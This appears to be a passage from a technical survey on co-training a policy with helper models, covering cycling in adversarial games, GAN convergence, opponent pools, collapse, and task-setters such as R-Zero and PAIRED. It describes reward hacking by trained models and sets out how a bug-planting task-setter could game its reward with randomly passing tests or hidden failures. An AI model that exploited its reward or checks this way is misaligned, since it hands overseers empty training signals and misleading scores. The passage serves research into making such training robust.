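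A learner that changes too quickly can also make the slower learner's signal less informative. *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (2026) studies a system in which one layer makes long-term decisions and another makes many short-term decisions between them. If the short-term layer changes too much within a period, that period's result reflects the short-term layer's learning more than the quality of the long-term decision. The convergence proof therefore links the two learning rates.

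For language models, the theory guides design more than it guarantees convergence. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) trains a monitor faster than the agent it watches, so that the monitor has nearly settled before the agent changes, but notes that convergence proofs for language models cover only highly simplified settings. Long alternating phases only partly meet the theory's requirement, because they give the helper time to adapt but then let the policy change a lot before the helper learns again. R-Zero's task-setter is therefore best matched to the policy at the start of each policy phase and worst at the end.

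## Cycling between the policy and the helper

Two models with opposed objectives can cycle forever, even if both learn from up-to-date signals. This can happen even in a game where each model controls a single number. The policy chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, and the helper chooses $y$ to make it large.

Let $x$ be how much more formal the policy's answers are than the reference answers, and let $y$ be the points a scorer deducts per unit of formality. A reference answer then scores 0 and the policy's answer scores $-xy$. Training the policy raises this score, and training the scorer lowers it. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where the policy's answers are as formal as the reference answers and the scorer ignores formality.

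### One game, several training rules

A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $x$ by $-\eta y$. With the helper frozen at $y = 1$, every step lowers $x$ by $\eta$. A policy that starts out too formal improves until it reaches $x = 0$. After that it exploits the helper, and its answers become ever more casual while its score, $-x$, rises without limit.

Now let both models learn at the same time, each using the other's current value:

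$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x$$

Squaring both and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01} \approx 1.005$ per step, or $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$ after 100 steps. The pair also rotates around the equilibrium by about 0.1 radians per step, so a full circle takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further out. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it; with $\eta = 0.01$, the distance still grows by about 3% per circle. For games with many parameters, where the product becomes $x^\top A y$, *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) derives a polynomial that gives growth by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2\lambda}$ per step, with one value of $\lambda$ for each independent direction in which the two sides interact.

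With infinitely small steps, the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate $2x(-y) + 2y(x) = 0$, so the pair moves in an exact circle. Each model responds instantly to the other in this limit, so the opposed objectives rather than any delay cause the circling.

If the models take turns, the helper responds to the policy's new value:

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x'$$

The quantity $E = x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ now stays constant. To see this, note that $y' - \eta x' = y$ and $x' + \eta y = x$, so

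$$E' = x'^2 + y'(y' - \eta x') = x'^2 + y'y = x'(x' + \eta y) + y^2 = x'x + y^2 = E$$

For $\eta < 2$, a constant $E$ describes an ellipse. From $x = 1$, $y = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the distance from the origin stays between 0.976 and 1.026. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves a general version of this for games of the form $x^\top A y$. If the steps are small enough, taking turns keeps the models in a bounded region instead of letting them spiral outward, but they still cycle, and from almost every starting point they return arbitrarily close to where they began infinitely often.

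The averages of $x$ and $y$ do settle. Over $T$ steps, $x$ changes by $-\eta$ times the sum of the $y$ values. Since $x$ stays bounded, the average $y$ must shrink towards zero as $T$ grows, and the same argument applies to the average $x$. But developers deploy the latest policy, which is still somewhere on the orbit. Averaging the policy's weights over training is not a safe substitute, because a game between two neural networks lacks the convexity that guarantees a good average, as Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) point out in *Training GANs with Optimism*.

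A penalty on $y$ makes the orbit spiral inward. Subtracting $\frac{\gamma}{2}y^2$ from the helper's objective changes its step to $\eta(x - \gamma y)$. With infinitely small steps, the squared distance then changes at the rate $-2\gamma y^2$, which is negative whenever $y \neq 0$. With simultaneous steps, the update matrix has determinant $1 - \eta\gamma + \eta^2$, and while the pair is still circling, each step multiplies the distance on average by the square root of this determinant. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, that factor is about 0.954, which leaves roughly 1% of the distance after 100 steps. The penalty has to outweigh the outward drift, which requires $\gamma > \eta$.

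The penalty doesn't move the equilibrium, because $y$ is already zero there, but too strong a penalty slows convergence. Above $\gamma = 2$, the policy and helper no longer circle the equilibrium, and the helper stays near $y = x/\gamma$, so it pushes the policy only weakly. At $\gamma = 10$, the policy approaches equilibrium about ten times more slowly than at $\gamma = 2$.

### From the toy game to adversarial networks

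Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found nearly the same game inside a generative adversarial network (GAN). In their example, the Dirac-GAN, every real data point is at 0, the generator puts all its output at a single point $\theta$, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope $\psi$. The generator lowers, and the discriminator raises,

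$$L(\theta,\psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0)$$

With $f(t) = t$ this is the $xy$ game. The original GAN loss corresponds to $f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$, which changes the speed of the motion but not its shape. Mescheder and colleagues proved that infinitely small steps keep $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ constant, and that simultaneous steps move the parameters farther from equilibrium at any learning rate, unless they start there. In simulations, alternating steps produced stable cycles. The discriminator's slope is steepest just as the generator reaches the data, so the generator overshoots.

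Training the discriminator faster did not lead to convergence either. Unless $\theta$ is exactly zero, a steeper slope always improves the discriminator's objective, so the discriminator never settles, as the two-timescale argument requires it to.

The example depends on data concentrated on a thin set, such as a point or a surface in a larger space, where the discriminator can slope in directions that the data doesn't constrain. For distributions that fill the space, earlier work had proved convergence near the equilibrium. Mescheder and colleagues also found that training the Dirac-GAN with the alternative generator loss usually used in practice converges if the steps are infinitely small, though extremely slowly.

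Their remedy is a gradient penalty, which charges the discriminator for changing its score steeply around the real data:

$$R(\psi) = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_x D_\psi(x)\|^2\right]$$

In the Dirac-GAN this is $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, the same penalty that turned the orbit into an inward spiral. For GANs in general, Mescheder and colleagues proved that both simultaneous and alternating training converge if they start close enough to equilibrium and use small enough steps, which does not guarantee convergence from an ordinary starting point. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that the discriminator can detect any departure from it, and that the loss and the set of equilibria satisfy some smoothness conditions. With a popular version of the penalty that pulls the gradient's size towards 1 instead of 0, training does not converge in the Dirac-GAN.

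These assumptions fit a language-model helper poorly. A small policy may be unable to reproduce a much larger model's answers, and it learns from sampled rewards instead of exact gradients. Text is also discrete, so the derivative of a score with respect to its input is defined only after the words are converted to vectors.

Optimistic updates leave the objective alone and change the step. Each model assumes that the latest change in its gradient will repeat:

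$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 2\eta y_t + \eta y_{t-1}, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 2\eta x_t - \eta x_{t-1}$$

In the previous step $y$ rose by about $\eta x$, so the policy's step is roughly $-\eta(y + \eta x)$. The extra $-\eta^2 x$ pulls $x$ towards zero, and a matching term does the same for $y$. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by about $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$. With $\eta = 0.1$, 61% of the distance remains after 100 steps, whereas plain simultaneous steps would increase it to 164%. The method is due to Popov and resurfaced in work on GANs, according to *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (2022).

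Daskalakis and colleagues proved that with optimistic updates, the latest pair of models ends up near equilibrium, not just the average over training, and that smaller steps bring it closer. The theorem covers games of the form $x^\top A y$ with unconstrained $x$ and $y$, exact gradients, small steps and a particular initialization. In simulations, the method also worked with noisy gradients if the batches were large enough. Under ordinary gradient steps, training the discriminator many times per generator update narrowed the cycles but did not remove them. With optimistic updates, the two models did best when they took equal numbers of steps, since extra updates make the opponent harder to predict.

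### Strategies that beat one another in a ring

Cycling can occur without gradients. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always trains against the opponent's latest strategy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new strategy beats the opponent's current one, but the player makes no overall progress because the strategies are non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

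In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) counted such rings among programs that compete in Core War, a game in which each program tries to crash the others inside a simulated computer. The runs began from 96 human-written programs. GPT-4.1 mini proposed changes to the programs, and an evolutionary search kept the successful versions. In each round, a new program evolved to defeat either the previous round's champion alone or up to ten earlier champions. Training against up to ten champions instead of one reduced the number of three-program rings by 77%.

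The language model's weights never changed, so this is evidence about competing strategies, not co-trained networks. A ring shows only that cycling is possible, since the champions might never cycle through it. Rings can also coexist with progress, because even with a history of one opponent, later champions beat or tied a larger share of human-written programs they had not trained against.

Training against a pool of past opponents helps because it changes which strategy scores best. For example, rock-paper-scissors could have a fourth, cautious strategy that wins 60% of its games against each of the other three. If the latest opponent always plays rock, paper wins 100% of the time and the cautious strategy wins 60%, so training against that opponent alone favors paper. Against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, each of those three averages 50%, counting a tie as half a win, while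 the cautious strategy still wins 60%, so training favors the cautious strategy.

In fictitious play, each side responds to the average of everything the other has played. The newest opponent is one tenth of the mix in round ten and one hundredth in round 100, so the mix changes less and less. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which has no cautious strategy, the players still switch between pure strategies, but each phase lasts longer and each strategy's average share approaches one third. The policy-space response oracles (PSRO) method instead chooses the weights of past strategies by solving a smaller game between them. Kumar and colleagues used a simpler version, putting the new program into one environment with all the earlier champions.

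A pool of old helpers takes up storage, and the helpers have to run again during training. PSRO needs results for each pairing of policy and helper, so ten of each means 100 pairings. A pool also slows adaptation, because a much better helper added in round ten is used in only a tenth of the training.

Pools also don't stop every kind of cycle. In the $xy$ game, suppose part of the helper's gradient comes from the policy's recent values of $x$. If those values span exactly one lap, they average about zero, which slows the circling without ending it. A shorter span adds a delay, which widens the orbit.

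### Keeping old answers in the discriminator's data

Storing a policy's old answers takes less memory and compute than storing and running old models. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, using generative adversarial distillation of GPT-5-Chat. The standard method trains the discriminator only on the policy's current answers. If the policy stops hallucinating and starts refusing to answer, the discriminator gets no new examples of hallucinations and may become worse at penalizing them. The policy can then start hallucinating again.

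Ma and colleagues kept a pool of 4,096 comparisons, each with a prompt, GPT-5-Chat's answer and an earlier answer from the policy. They drew half of each discriminator batch from this pool. The old comparisons replaced new ones, so the discriminator trained on no more data than before. The policy's updates still used only fresh answers.

They show why this steadies the reward. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, an ideal discriminator's score is, up to a constant,

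$$\log \frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that GPT-5-Chat gives the answer and $q$ is its frequency among the policy answers used for training. Suppose GPT-5-Chat gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the policy has just swung to 20% and 80%. The score gap in favor of A is $\log 16 \approx 2.77$. If half the training answers come from a period when the policy was evenly split, $q$ becomes 35% and 65%, and the gap falls to about 2.01. The reward still favors A but reacts less to the swing.

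The same formula shows a drawback of keeping old answers in the discriminator's training data. Once the policy reaches the correct split of 80% A and 20% B, a discriminator trained only on current answers would score A and B equally. If half its data comes from the evenly split period, $q$ is 65% and 35%, and A still scores about 0.77 higher than B. This pushes the policy past its target until the old answers leave the pool.

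The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as policies, with three paired training runs for each. Three language models judged the answers on four sets of prompts. Training with the pool raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over standard training, depending on the policy and the judge, and scored higher in all 24 combinations of policy, judge and prompt set. These combinations share prompts and answers, so they aren't 24 independent tests.

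Evidence on the oscillation itself comes from a single run of 748 updates. Before each update, Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator ranked GPT-5-Chat's answer above a fresh one from the policy:

| Discriminator accuracy | Current answers only | With the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over the run | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Minimum | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Times below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

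A dip below 0.5 could mean that the policy had returned to a kind of answer the discriminator no longer penalized, but a new kind of answer or an unlucky batch would look the same. Only six dips occurred, in fewer than 1% of the updates. The pool also held only about 16 steps' worth of answers, too few to span a slow cycle. The results support using old answers to steady the reward, but they don't establish that the standard method was cycling.

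### Do task-setters return to old questions?

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) claims that R-Zero's task-setter can reuse a successful type of question in every round because R-Zero penalizes similar questions only within a batch. The paper calls this "mode cycling".

The R-Diverse paper measured repetition by having a language model turn each question into a short program that solves it, so that a puzzle about chickens and rabbits would resemble one about cars and motorcycles. GPT-4o then judged whether each new question duplicated any of the three most similar questions from earlier rounds. In R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% over the run. In R-Diverse, the paper's own system, it fell from 59% to 53%.

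The absolute figures are probably too high, since GPT-4o had instructions to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt and to count questions that used the same core method as duplicates. The archive of earlier questions also grows every round, which makes a match easier to find. Growth alone doesn't force the share of duplicates up, since the share fell in R-Diverse, but R-Diverse trained its task-setter to avoid similarity on the same measure used to pick the three neighbors.

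A more basic problem is that duplicates appear both when a task-setter cycles and when it gets stuck. A task-setter that moves from algebra to geometry and back is cycling, but one that never leaves algebra also produces duplicates. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of R-Zero and found that nearly all the narrowing of its questions happened between the first and second rounds, after which the measures leveled off. This suggests that the task-setter got stuck, and there was no sign that it returned to anything it had left.

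R-Diverse's remedy would help in either case. It penalizes new questions for resembling the closest earlier question and the archive as a whole, and it draws 30% of the policy's training questions from earlier rounds. With a 4-billion-parameter model, its average on seven math benchmarks rose in every round and reached 52.6% in the fifth, while R-Zero peaked at 49.1% and ended at 42.9%. Removing only the similarity penalties lowered R-Diverse's result to 49.9%, and removing only the old training questions lowered it to 51.2%. Memory of past questions clearly improved the policy, though it may not have broken a cycle.

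### Testing every policy against every helper

A training curve can't identify a cycle, because each point pairs a new policy with a new helper. Saving both models at intervals and testing every policy with every helper separates the two changes. Take checkpoints of the $xy$ game a quarter of a lap apart, with $(x, y)$ at $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(1,-1)$ and back at $(1,1)$. The policy's scores, $-xy$, are:

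| | Helper 1 | Helper 2 | Helper 3 | Helper 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Policy 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Policy 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Policy 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Policy 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The policy goes from losing to winning and back to losing against the first helper, while its scores against the third do the opposite. Steady progress would raise the scores in every column, and general damage to the policy would lower them all. Random noise also produces reversals, but these should disappear when the developer repeats the test with new samples or a new training run.

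Checkpoints have to be close enough together to reveal cycling. With steps of 0.1, a cycle takes about 63 steps, so saving the models every 63 steps would make the policy and helper look almost motionless even as they cycle. The run also has to cover more than one cycle, since half a cycle looks like drift.

Li and colleagues published such a grid for R-Diverse, with 200 questions per round and reference answers from GPT-4o. The first policy solved 55.0% of the first round's questions and 41.0% of the fifth's, while the fifth policy solved 60.5% and 50.5% of the same two sets. The questions became harder and the policy improved on both sets, which is the pattern expected from progress without cycling. There were small reversals, such as a fall from 54.0% to 52.5% between the second and third policies on second-round questions, but that is a difference of three questions.

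Fan and colleagues' grid for R-Zero has one clear reversal, at the fourth task-setter. One reversal in five rounds could be the start of a cycle, a single bad update or drift in the task-setter. None of the R-Zero, R-Diverse or persistent-negative results shows a policy losing to an old helper it had learned to beat and later beating it again. Sustained cycling has been proved for the small games, but for these language models it remains a plausible interpretation of a few irregular curves.

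Noise alone can make a score rise and fall between rounds. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the smaller R-Diverse policy scored 11.7%, 2.2%, 6.3%, 16.0% and 11.0% in successive rounds, while its average over all seven math benchmarks never fell.

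## Collapse when one model outpaces the other

Training can also stall because one model learns faster than the other. A co-trained scorer that learns too slowly has the same weakness as a frozen one, because the policy learns to exploit its errors before retraining corrects them. A scorer that learns too quickly recognizes everything the policy writes and gives it all nearly the same low score, so the policy gets no guidance. Chi and colleagues' discriminator had this problem when they skipped the policy's warm-up.

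Papers use "collapse" for several failures, which need different measurements:

| Failure | What disappears | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of signal | Reward differences that track quality | Spread of raw rewards within a group, checked against outside labels |
| Mode collapse | Variety among outputs | Effective number of distinct outputs, such as the Vendi score |
| Entropy collapse | Randomness in the choice of each token | Average entropy per token |

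The Vendi score compares every pair of outputs and converts their similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs. For example, if 100 outputs consist of ten completely dissimilar outputs, each repeated ten times, the score is 10.

One failure can occur without the others. A task-setter that always writes the same puzzle about trains but picks the numbers at random has lost variety, though its entropy may stay high. A policy that always gives the same answer to a given prompt has zero entropy, but its answers can vary as much as the prompts do.

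### When every answer gets nearly the same score

Suppose a discriminator estimates the probability that an answer comes from the reference data, and it gives four of the policy's answers 0.020, 0.021, 0.019 and 0.020. The mean is 0.020 and the standard deviation is about 0.0007. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 would produce the same advantages.

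A nearly flat reward therefore doesn't lead to a small update. If the differences of 0.001 are noise, training still makes the second answer more likely and the third less likely, as strongly as if their scores were far apart. Small differences can be informative, since dividing by the standard deviation only changes their scale. But the discriminator is trained to separate the policy's answers from the reference answers, not to rank the policy's answers. Once the separation is easy, the remaining differences may have nothing to do with quality.

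Leaving out the division makes the advantages 0, 0.001, −0.001 and 0, about 1,400 times smaller. Adding 0.01 to the standard deviation before dividing would instead make the nonzero ones about ±0.09. Either change limits the damage from noise, but neither restores the missing signal. Developers also need to log the raw spread, because the normalized advantages look healthy whether that spread is large or tiny.

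### Opposite schedules for music and video

One remedy is to keep the scorer from outpacing the policy, as Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) did in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*. Their policy accompanies a live melody and must choose each chord before it receives the note being played. Frozen reward models score how well the chords fit the melody. Policies trained only on these rewards exploited them by repeating a few simple chords, a form of mode collapse. One musician who played with such a system complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

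Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that reads only the chords and estimates the probability $D(y)$ that they come from the training data. The policy earns an extra reward of

$$-\log(1 - D(y))$$

If the discriminator becomes too good, $D(y)$ is close to zero for everything the policy plays, and so is the extra reward. The policy then learns only from the frozen reward models, which it can exploit.

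For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator is updated once after every five. After that, it is updated only when the average extra reward over the last three policy updates exceeds 1. For a single output, a reward of 1 corresponds to a $D(y)$ of about 63%, so the discriminator is updated only when the policy fools it fairly often. Over the run's 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator received 67 updates, only 27 of them during the last 800.

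Over three training runs, the average Vendi score on test melodies, a measure of variety, was 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 with the same frozen reward models but no discriminator. The original music scored 27.9. The melody note also belonged to the chord slightly more often with the discriminator, 49.7% of the time compared with 47.7%. With a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, adding the discriminator raised the Vendi score from 16.9 to 26.6. No arm froze the discriminator, so the results show that adding a co-trained one helps, but not that it had to keep learning.

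The discriminator was less useful when it could also read the melody. The Vendi score fell from 26.6 to 23.5, perhaps because the discriminator memorized particular pairs of melodies and chords. The discriminator also did not prevent every kind of exploitation. Without separate rule-based penalties, the policy learned to write invalid chord sequences.

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite, updating the scorer 5 to 10 times for each step of the policy. The policy is a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, and the scorer judges its noisy internal representation of an unfinished video. The generator receives the gradient of the score directly, so it learns to exploit the scorer very quickly. In a run with a frozen scorer and no term anchoring the generator to real videos, its videos began to blur around step 15 and collapsed by step 100.

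The next table uses measures from the VBench benchmark. All the trained versions in it keep a term that anchors the generator to real videos.

| Training | Motion | Image quality | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.06 | 67.91 | 81.38 |
| Frozen scorer, step 500 | 67.06 | 60.01 | 80.60 |
| Basic co-training, step 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 73.42 |
| CORE, step 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 84.05 |

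Basic co-training did worse than freezing the helper. It improved the videos at first, then made them almost motionless, which raised the scores for consistency between frames. The generator was trained toward a fixed score of 0.9 that it never reached, so the reward kept influencing its training at every step.

CORE instead trains the generator only to match the scorer's rating of a real video for the same prompt. That part of the loss is zero once the ratings match, which happened in 44% of generator steps. Another term pulls the generated video's features toward those of the real one. The scorer also learns to rank good real videos above poor real ones, which gives it a training signal even when generated videos are hard to tell from real ones.

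The size of CORE's advantage is uncertain. In the main results, it leads the frozen scorer by 3.45 points, nearly all from increased motion. But the paper's appendix lists two runs of the full method at step 600 that average only 81.0 and 81.4, compared with 80.8 for the frozen scorer. Training with the full method's objective lasted only 100 generator steps after a shared warm start, so a later collapse remains possible.

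The number of updates is a poor guide to how fast a scorer learns. The music discriminator was a full eight-layer network, and its peak learning rate was 180 times the policy's. CORE trained only a small module on top of features shared with the generator, at 1.5 times the generator's learning rate. A crude measure of relative speed is the number of scorer updates per policy update multiplied by the ratio of learning rates. This is 36 for the music discriminator during warm-up and between 7.5 and 15 for CORE. By this measure, the music discriminator, which needed holding back, learned faster. Frequent updates did not make CORE's scorer overpowering, since it could barely separate real videos from generated ones and gave both an average score of about 0.55.

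The two policies also use the score differently. The music policy receives one number for each finished sequence and can learn only from differences between its samples. The video generator receives a gradient, which can show it how to improve even if all its current videos score the same, but can also lead it to an exploit within a few dozen steps. The video system therefore needs an up-to-date scorer more than the music system does. Neither paper compares different update ratios, so these explanations are untested.

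### Task-setters that succeed without teaching anything

A task-setter's reward usually depends on how often the policy succeeds rather than how much it learns. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable task-setter could earn the maximum reward forever while the policy learns nothing useful.

In their system, one 32-billion-parameter model plants bugs in real software projects and also learns to repair them. Each bug has to pass automatic checks, for example that it makes some working tests fail. The model then attempts each repair several times, typically eight. If a share $s$ of the attempts succeed, the bug earns $1 - 1.8s$, or −0.8 if all or none of them succeed. For a bug with a true success rate of $p$, the expected reward with eight attempts works out as

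$$R(p) = 1 - 1.8\left[p + (1-p)^8\right]$$

This peaks at about $p = 0.26$, close to the paper's rough figure of 0.2. Harder bugs would earn more if the policy sometimes repaired them, but all eight attempts are too likely to fail.

If the task-setter can write the tests, it can write one that passes at random 26% of the time. This is a dominant strategy because it gives the task-setter the best possible expected reward whatever the policy does. Requiring tests to give the same result each time doesn't solve the problem, because a test can compute a seemingly random result from the text of the code. If the task-setter can't write the tests, it could hide a random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code so that the policy can't find it. Wei and colleagues note that this version is not strictly dominant, since the policy could make matters worse, but the policy would have no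 incentive to do so.

With a success rate of 26%, about 91% of groups would contain both successes and failures. Nearly all of them would pass the usual test of usefulness for GRPO, even though the rewards would be random. A wide spread of rewards therefore doesn't prove that the policy is receiving a signal.

A task-setter with less freedom could still narrow its tasks to one kind whose difficulty it can adjust. It could set long multiplications and add digits as the policy improves, or chain several problems together and require the policy to solve them all. If the policy solves each problem 70% of the time, it solves a chain of four 24% of the time. Once it solves each problem 90% of the time, a chain of 13 gives about the same success rate, 25%. The policy learns something at first, but the tasks have collapsed to one type, and its progress on that type eventually stops.

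This argument is about optimal play, and a task-setter may never find these strategies, especially if it doesn't know how its training works. In the experiments, self-play raised the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 10.4 points. Rewarding bugs only for passing the checks, regardless of difficulty, worked almost as well. The difficulty reward was probably too noisy to have much effect, so it also put little pressure on the task-setter to find a degenerate strategy.

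Bugs became trivial when the prompt gave little guidance. Many were one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and this version trained the policy worst. But Wei and colleagues also found that training only on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs did worse than continued self-play, much as other policies outgrew their frozen task-setters. They recommend basing tasks on large, varied collections of real code and keeping the task-setter close to its original instructions.

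### Rewarding regret instead of failure

Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), a method that Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, uses a second learner to discourage impossible tasks. The task-setter builds a maze, and both the policy (the protagonist) and another agent (the antagonist) try to solve it. The task-setter's reward is the policy's regret, estimated as

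$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{policy})$$

where $U$ is each agent's total reward in the maze. The antagonist earns the same regret as the task-setter, so it has an incentive to solve mazes that the policy can't. Suppose success is worth 1:

| Maze | Policy's success | Antagonist's success | Reward for failure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
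| Open room | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Winding corridor | 30% | 90% | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A task-setter that is rewarded when the policy fails does best by walling off the goal, which makes the task impossible. Dennis and colleagues observed this with ordinary adversarial training. If the reward is instead regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the policy's score, the task-setter does best by choosing a corridor that leads to the goal but that the policy can't yet solve. Once the policy can solve it, the task-setter has to find something harder.

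True regret would also be zero for a test that passes at random, since both agents would succeed equally often. In practice, though, Dennis and colleagues estimated regret as the antagonist's best result minus the policy's average. With eight attempts each, a random test with success rate $p$ has an expected estimate of

$$1 - (1-p)^8 - p$$

which peaks at the same 26% as the bug-planting reward, with a value of 0.65. A maze-builder can't set coin flips as tasks, but a task-setter that writes programs could exploit this estimate.

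At an equilibrium of the PAIRED game, the policy minimizes its worst-case regret. If success is clearly worth more than failure and some policy can solve every solvable task, this policy does too. But training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, as Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*.

In a car-racing simulation, Jiang and colleagues found that the task-setter exploited differences between the policy and the antagonist by designing ever simpler tracks that happened to favor the antagonist. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) traced this to the policy falling behind early and never recovering. After 5 million training steps, the policy still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist handled easily, although both had trained on the same tracks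 with the same algorithm. These easy tracks therefore had high regret, so the task-setter kept producing them.

In mazes, the task-setter's entropy fell sharply before training ended, and the task-setter settled on a narrow set of designs. Mediratta and colleagues added an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its choices random. They also trained the policy to imitate the antagonist so that the policy could catch up.

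| Training | Average success on 12 test mazes |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| With imitation | 18% |
| With entropy bonus | 45% |
| With both | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

These are averages over five training runs. Mediratta and colleagues concluded that tuning the entropy bonus is crucial. But they applied the bonus to the task-setter and both agents, so some of the improvement may come from the policy exploring better. Imitation helped in these mazes only when combined with the bonus.

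Robust PLR, the method with the highest average, has no learned task-setter. It generates mazes at random, estimates the current policy's regret on each, and trains only on those with high estimates. In Jiang and colleagues' maze experiments, it did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion. So a fixed generator can beat a co-trained one when task selection adapts to the policy, though random search may work less well when useful tasks are rare.

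### Question writers that lose their variety

Language-model task-setters can narrow their range of questions just as quickly. In Dineen and colleagues' variant of R-Zero, the questions became both narrower and too easy between the first and second rounds. Higher scores on the paper's difficulty measure mean easier questions, and the average rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with 4-billion-parameter models and from 0.71 to 0.92 with 8-billion-parameter ones. R-Zero discards questions that score above 0.7, so most of the task-setter's questions were unusable.

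Common measures of repetition did not detect the loss of variety. Self-BLEU, which measures overlapping wording, stayed flat, as did the share of questions that differed clearly from those in earlier rounds. The loss did show up in the Vendi score and in epiplexity, an estimate of how much a model can learn from the questions. The task-setter's entropy also settled early, so mode collapse and entropy collapse occurred together here.

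Vocabulary dropout, Dineen and colleagues' remedy, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the task-setter's vocabulary in each batch by setting those tokens' probability to zero. It never blocks tokens needed for formatting. Because the blocked set keeps changing, the task-setter can't rely on one template or one way around the restriction. The method applies both while the task-setter trains and while it writes questions for the policy.

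With 8-billion-parameter models, ordinary co-training barely raised the policy's average on six math benchmarks, from 38.9% before training to 39.4%. Blocking 25% raised it to 43.8% instead. With the 4-billion models, blocking 15% raised the average from 38.3% to 39.3%, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5%. Blocking also hurt when an 8-billion task-setter wrote questions for a 4-billion policy.

The task-setter's questions were more varied, but a smaller share of its answers were correct. To separate the two effects, Dineen and colleagues kept only questions whose answers another model confirmed and trained a new 4-billion-parameter model on them. It averaged 41.3% when trained on questions written under vocabulary dropout and 38.2% when trained on questions written without it, so the gain came at least partly from the questions.

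Two other methods slow entropy loss by restraining updates to selected tokens. They raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average to about 41.5% but hardly changed the characteristics of the questions, such as length. So limiting entropy loss can help without making the tasks more varied.

### Entropy when one model plays both roles

For an answer $y$ to prompt $x$, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, estimate entropy from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it chose:

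$$H = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Entropy can collapse without any co-trained helper. In an experiment by Dineen and colleagues, ordinary GRPO on grade-school math lowered a model's entropy, averaged over many prompts, from 0.59 to 0.10. This corresponds to the typical token probability rising from about 55% to about 90%.

Chae and colleagues studied Absolute Zero, in which a single model writes and solves coding problems. Entropy fell during training at both sizes they tested, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It stayed higher in a 3-billion-parameter version with a "frozen" task-setter. Chae and colleagues suggest that in the standard version, updates from both roles put twice as much pressure on the same weights.

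The task-setter was only partly frozen, because the weights it shared with the policy kept changing as the model learned to solve problems. The result is therefore more about training one model on two objectives than about using a fixed task-setter. If the two had separate weights, updating the task-setter would not directly reduce the policy's entropy.

Higher entropy also doesn't show that the policy learned more. In Dineen and colleagues' grade-school experiment, a light version of vocabulary dropout ended with 3.8 times the entropy of ordinary GRPO but similar accuracy. Repeated sampling tests more directly whether losing entropy has left the policy unable to find some solutions. Chae and colleagues found that Absolute Zero's models did better than their untrained base models with a few attempts per problem. With many attempts, they did slightly worse, but that difference was not statistically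 significant.

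## Tacit collusion and private codes between co-trained models

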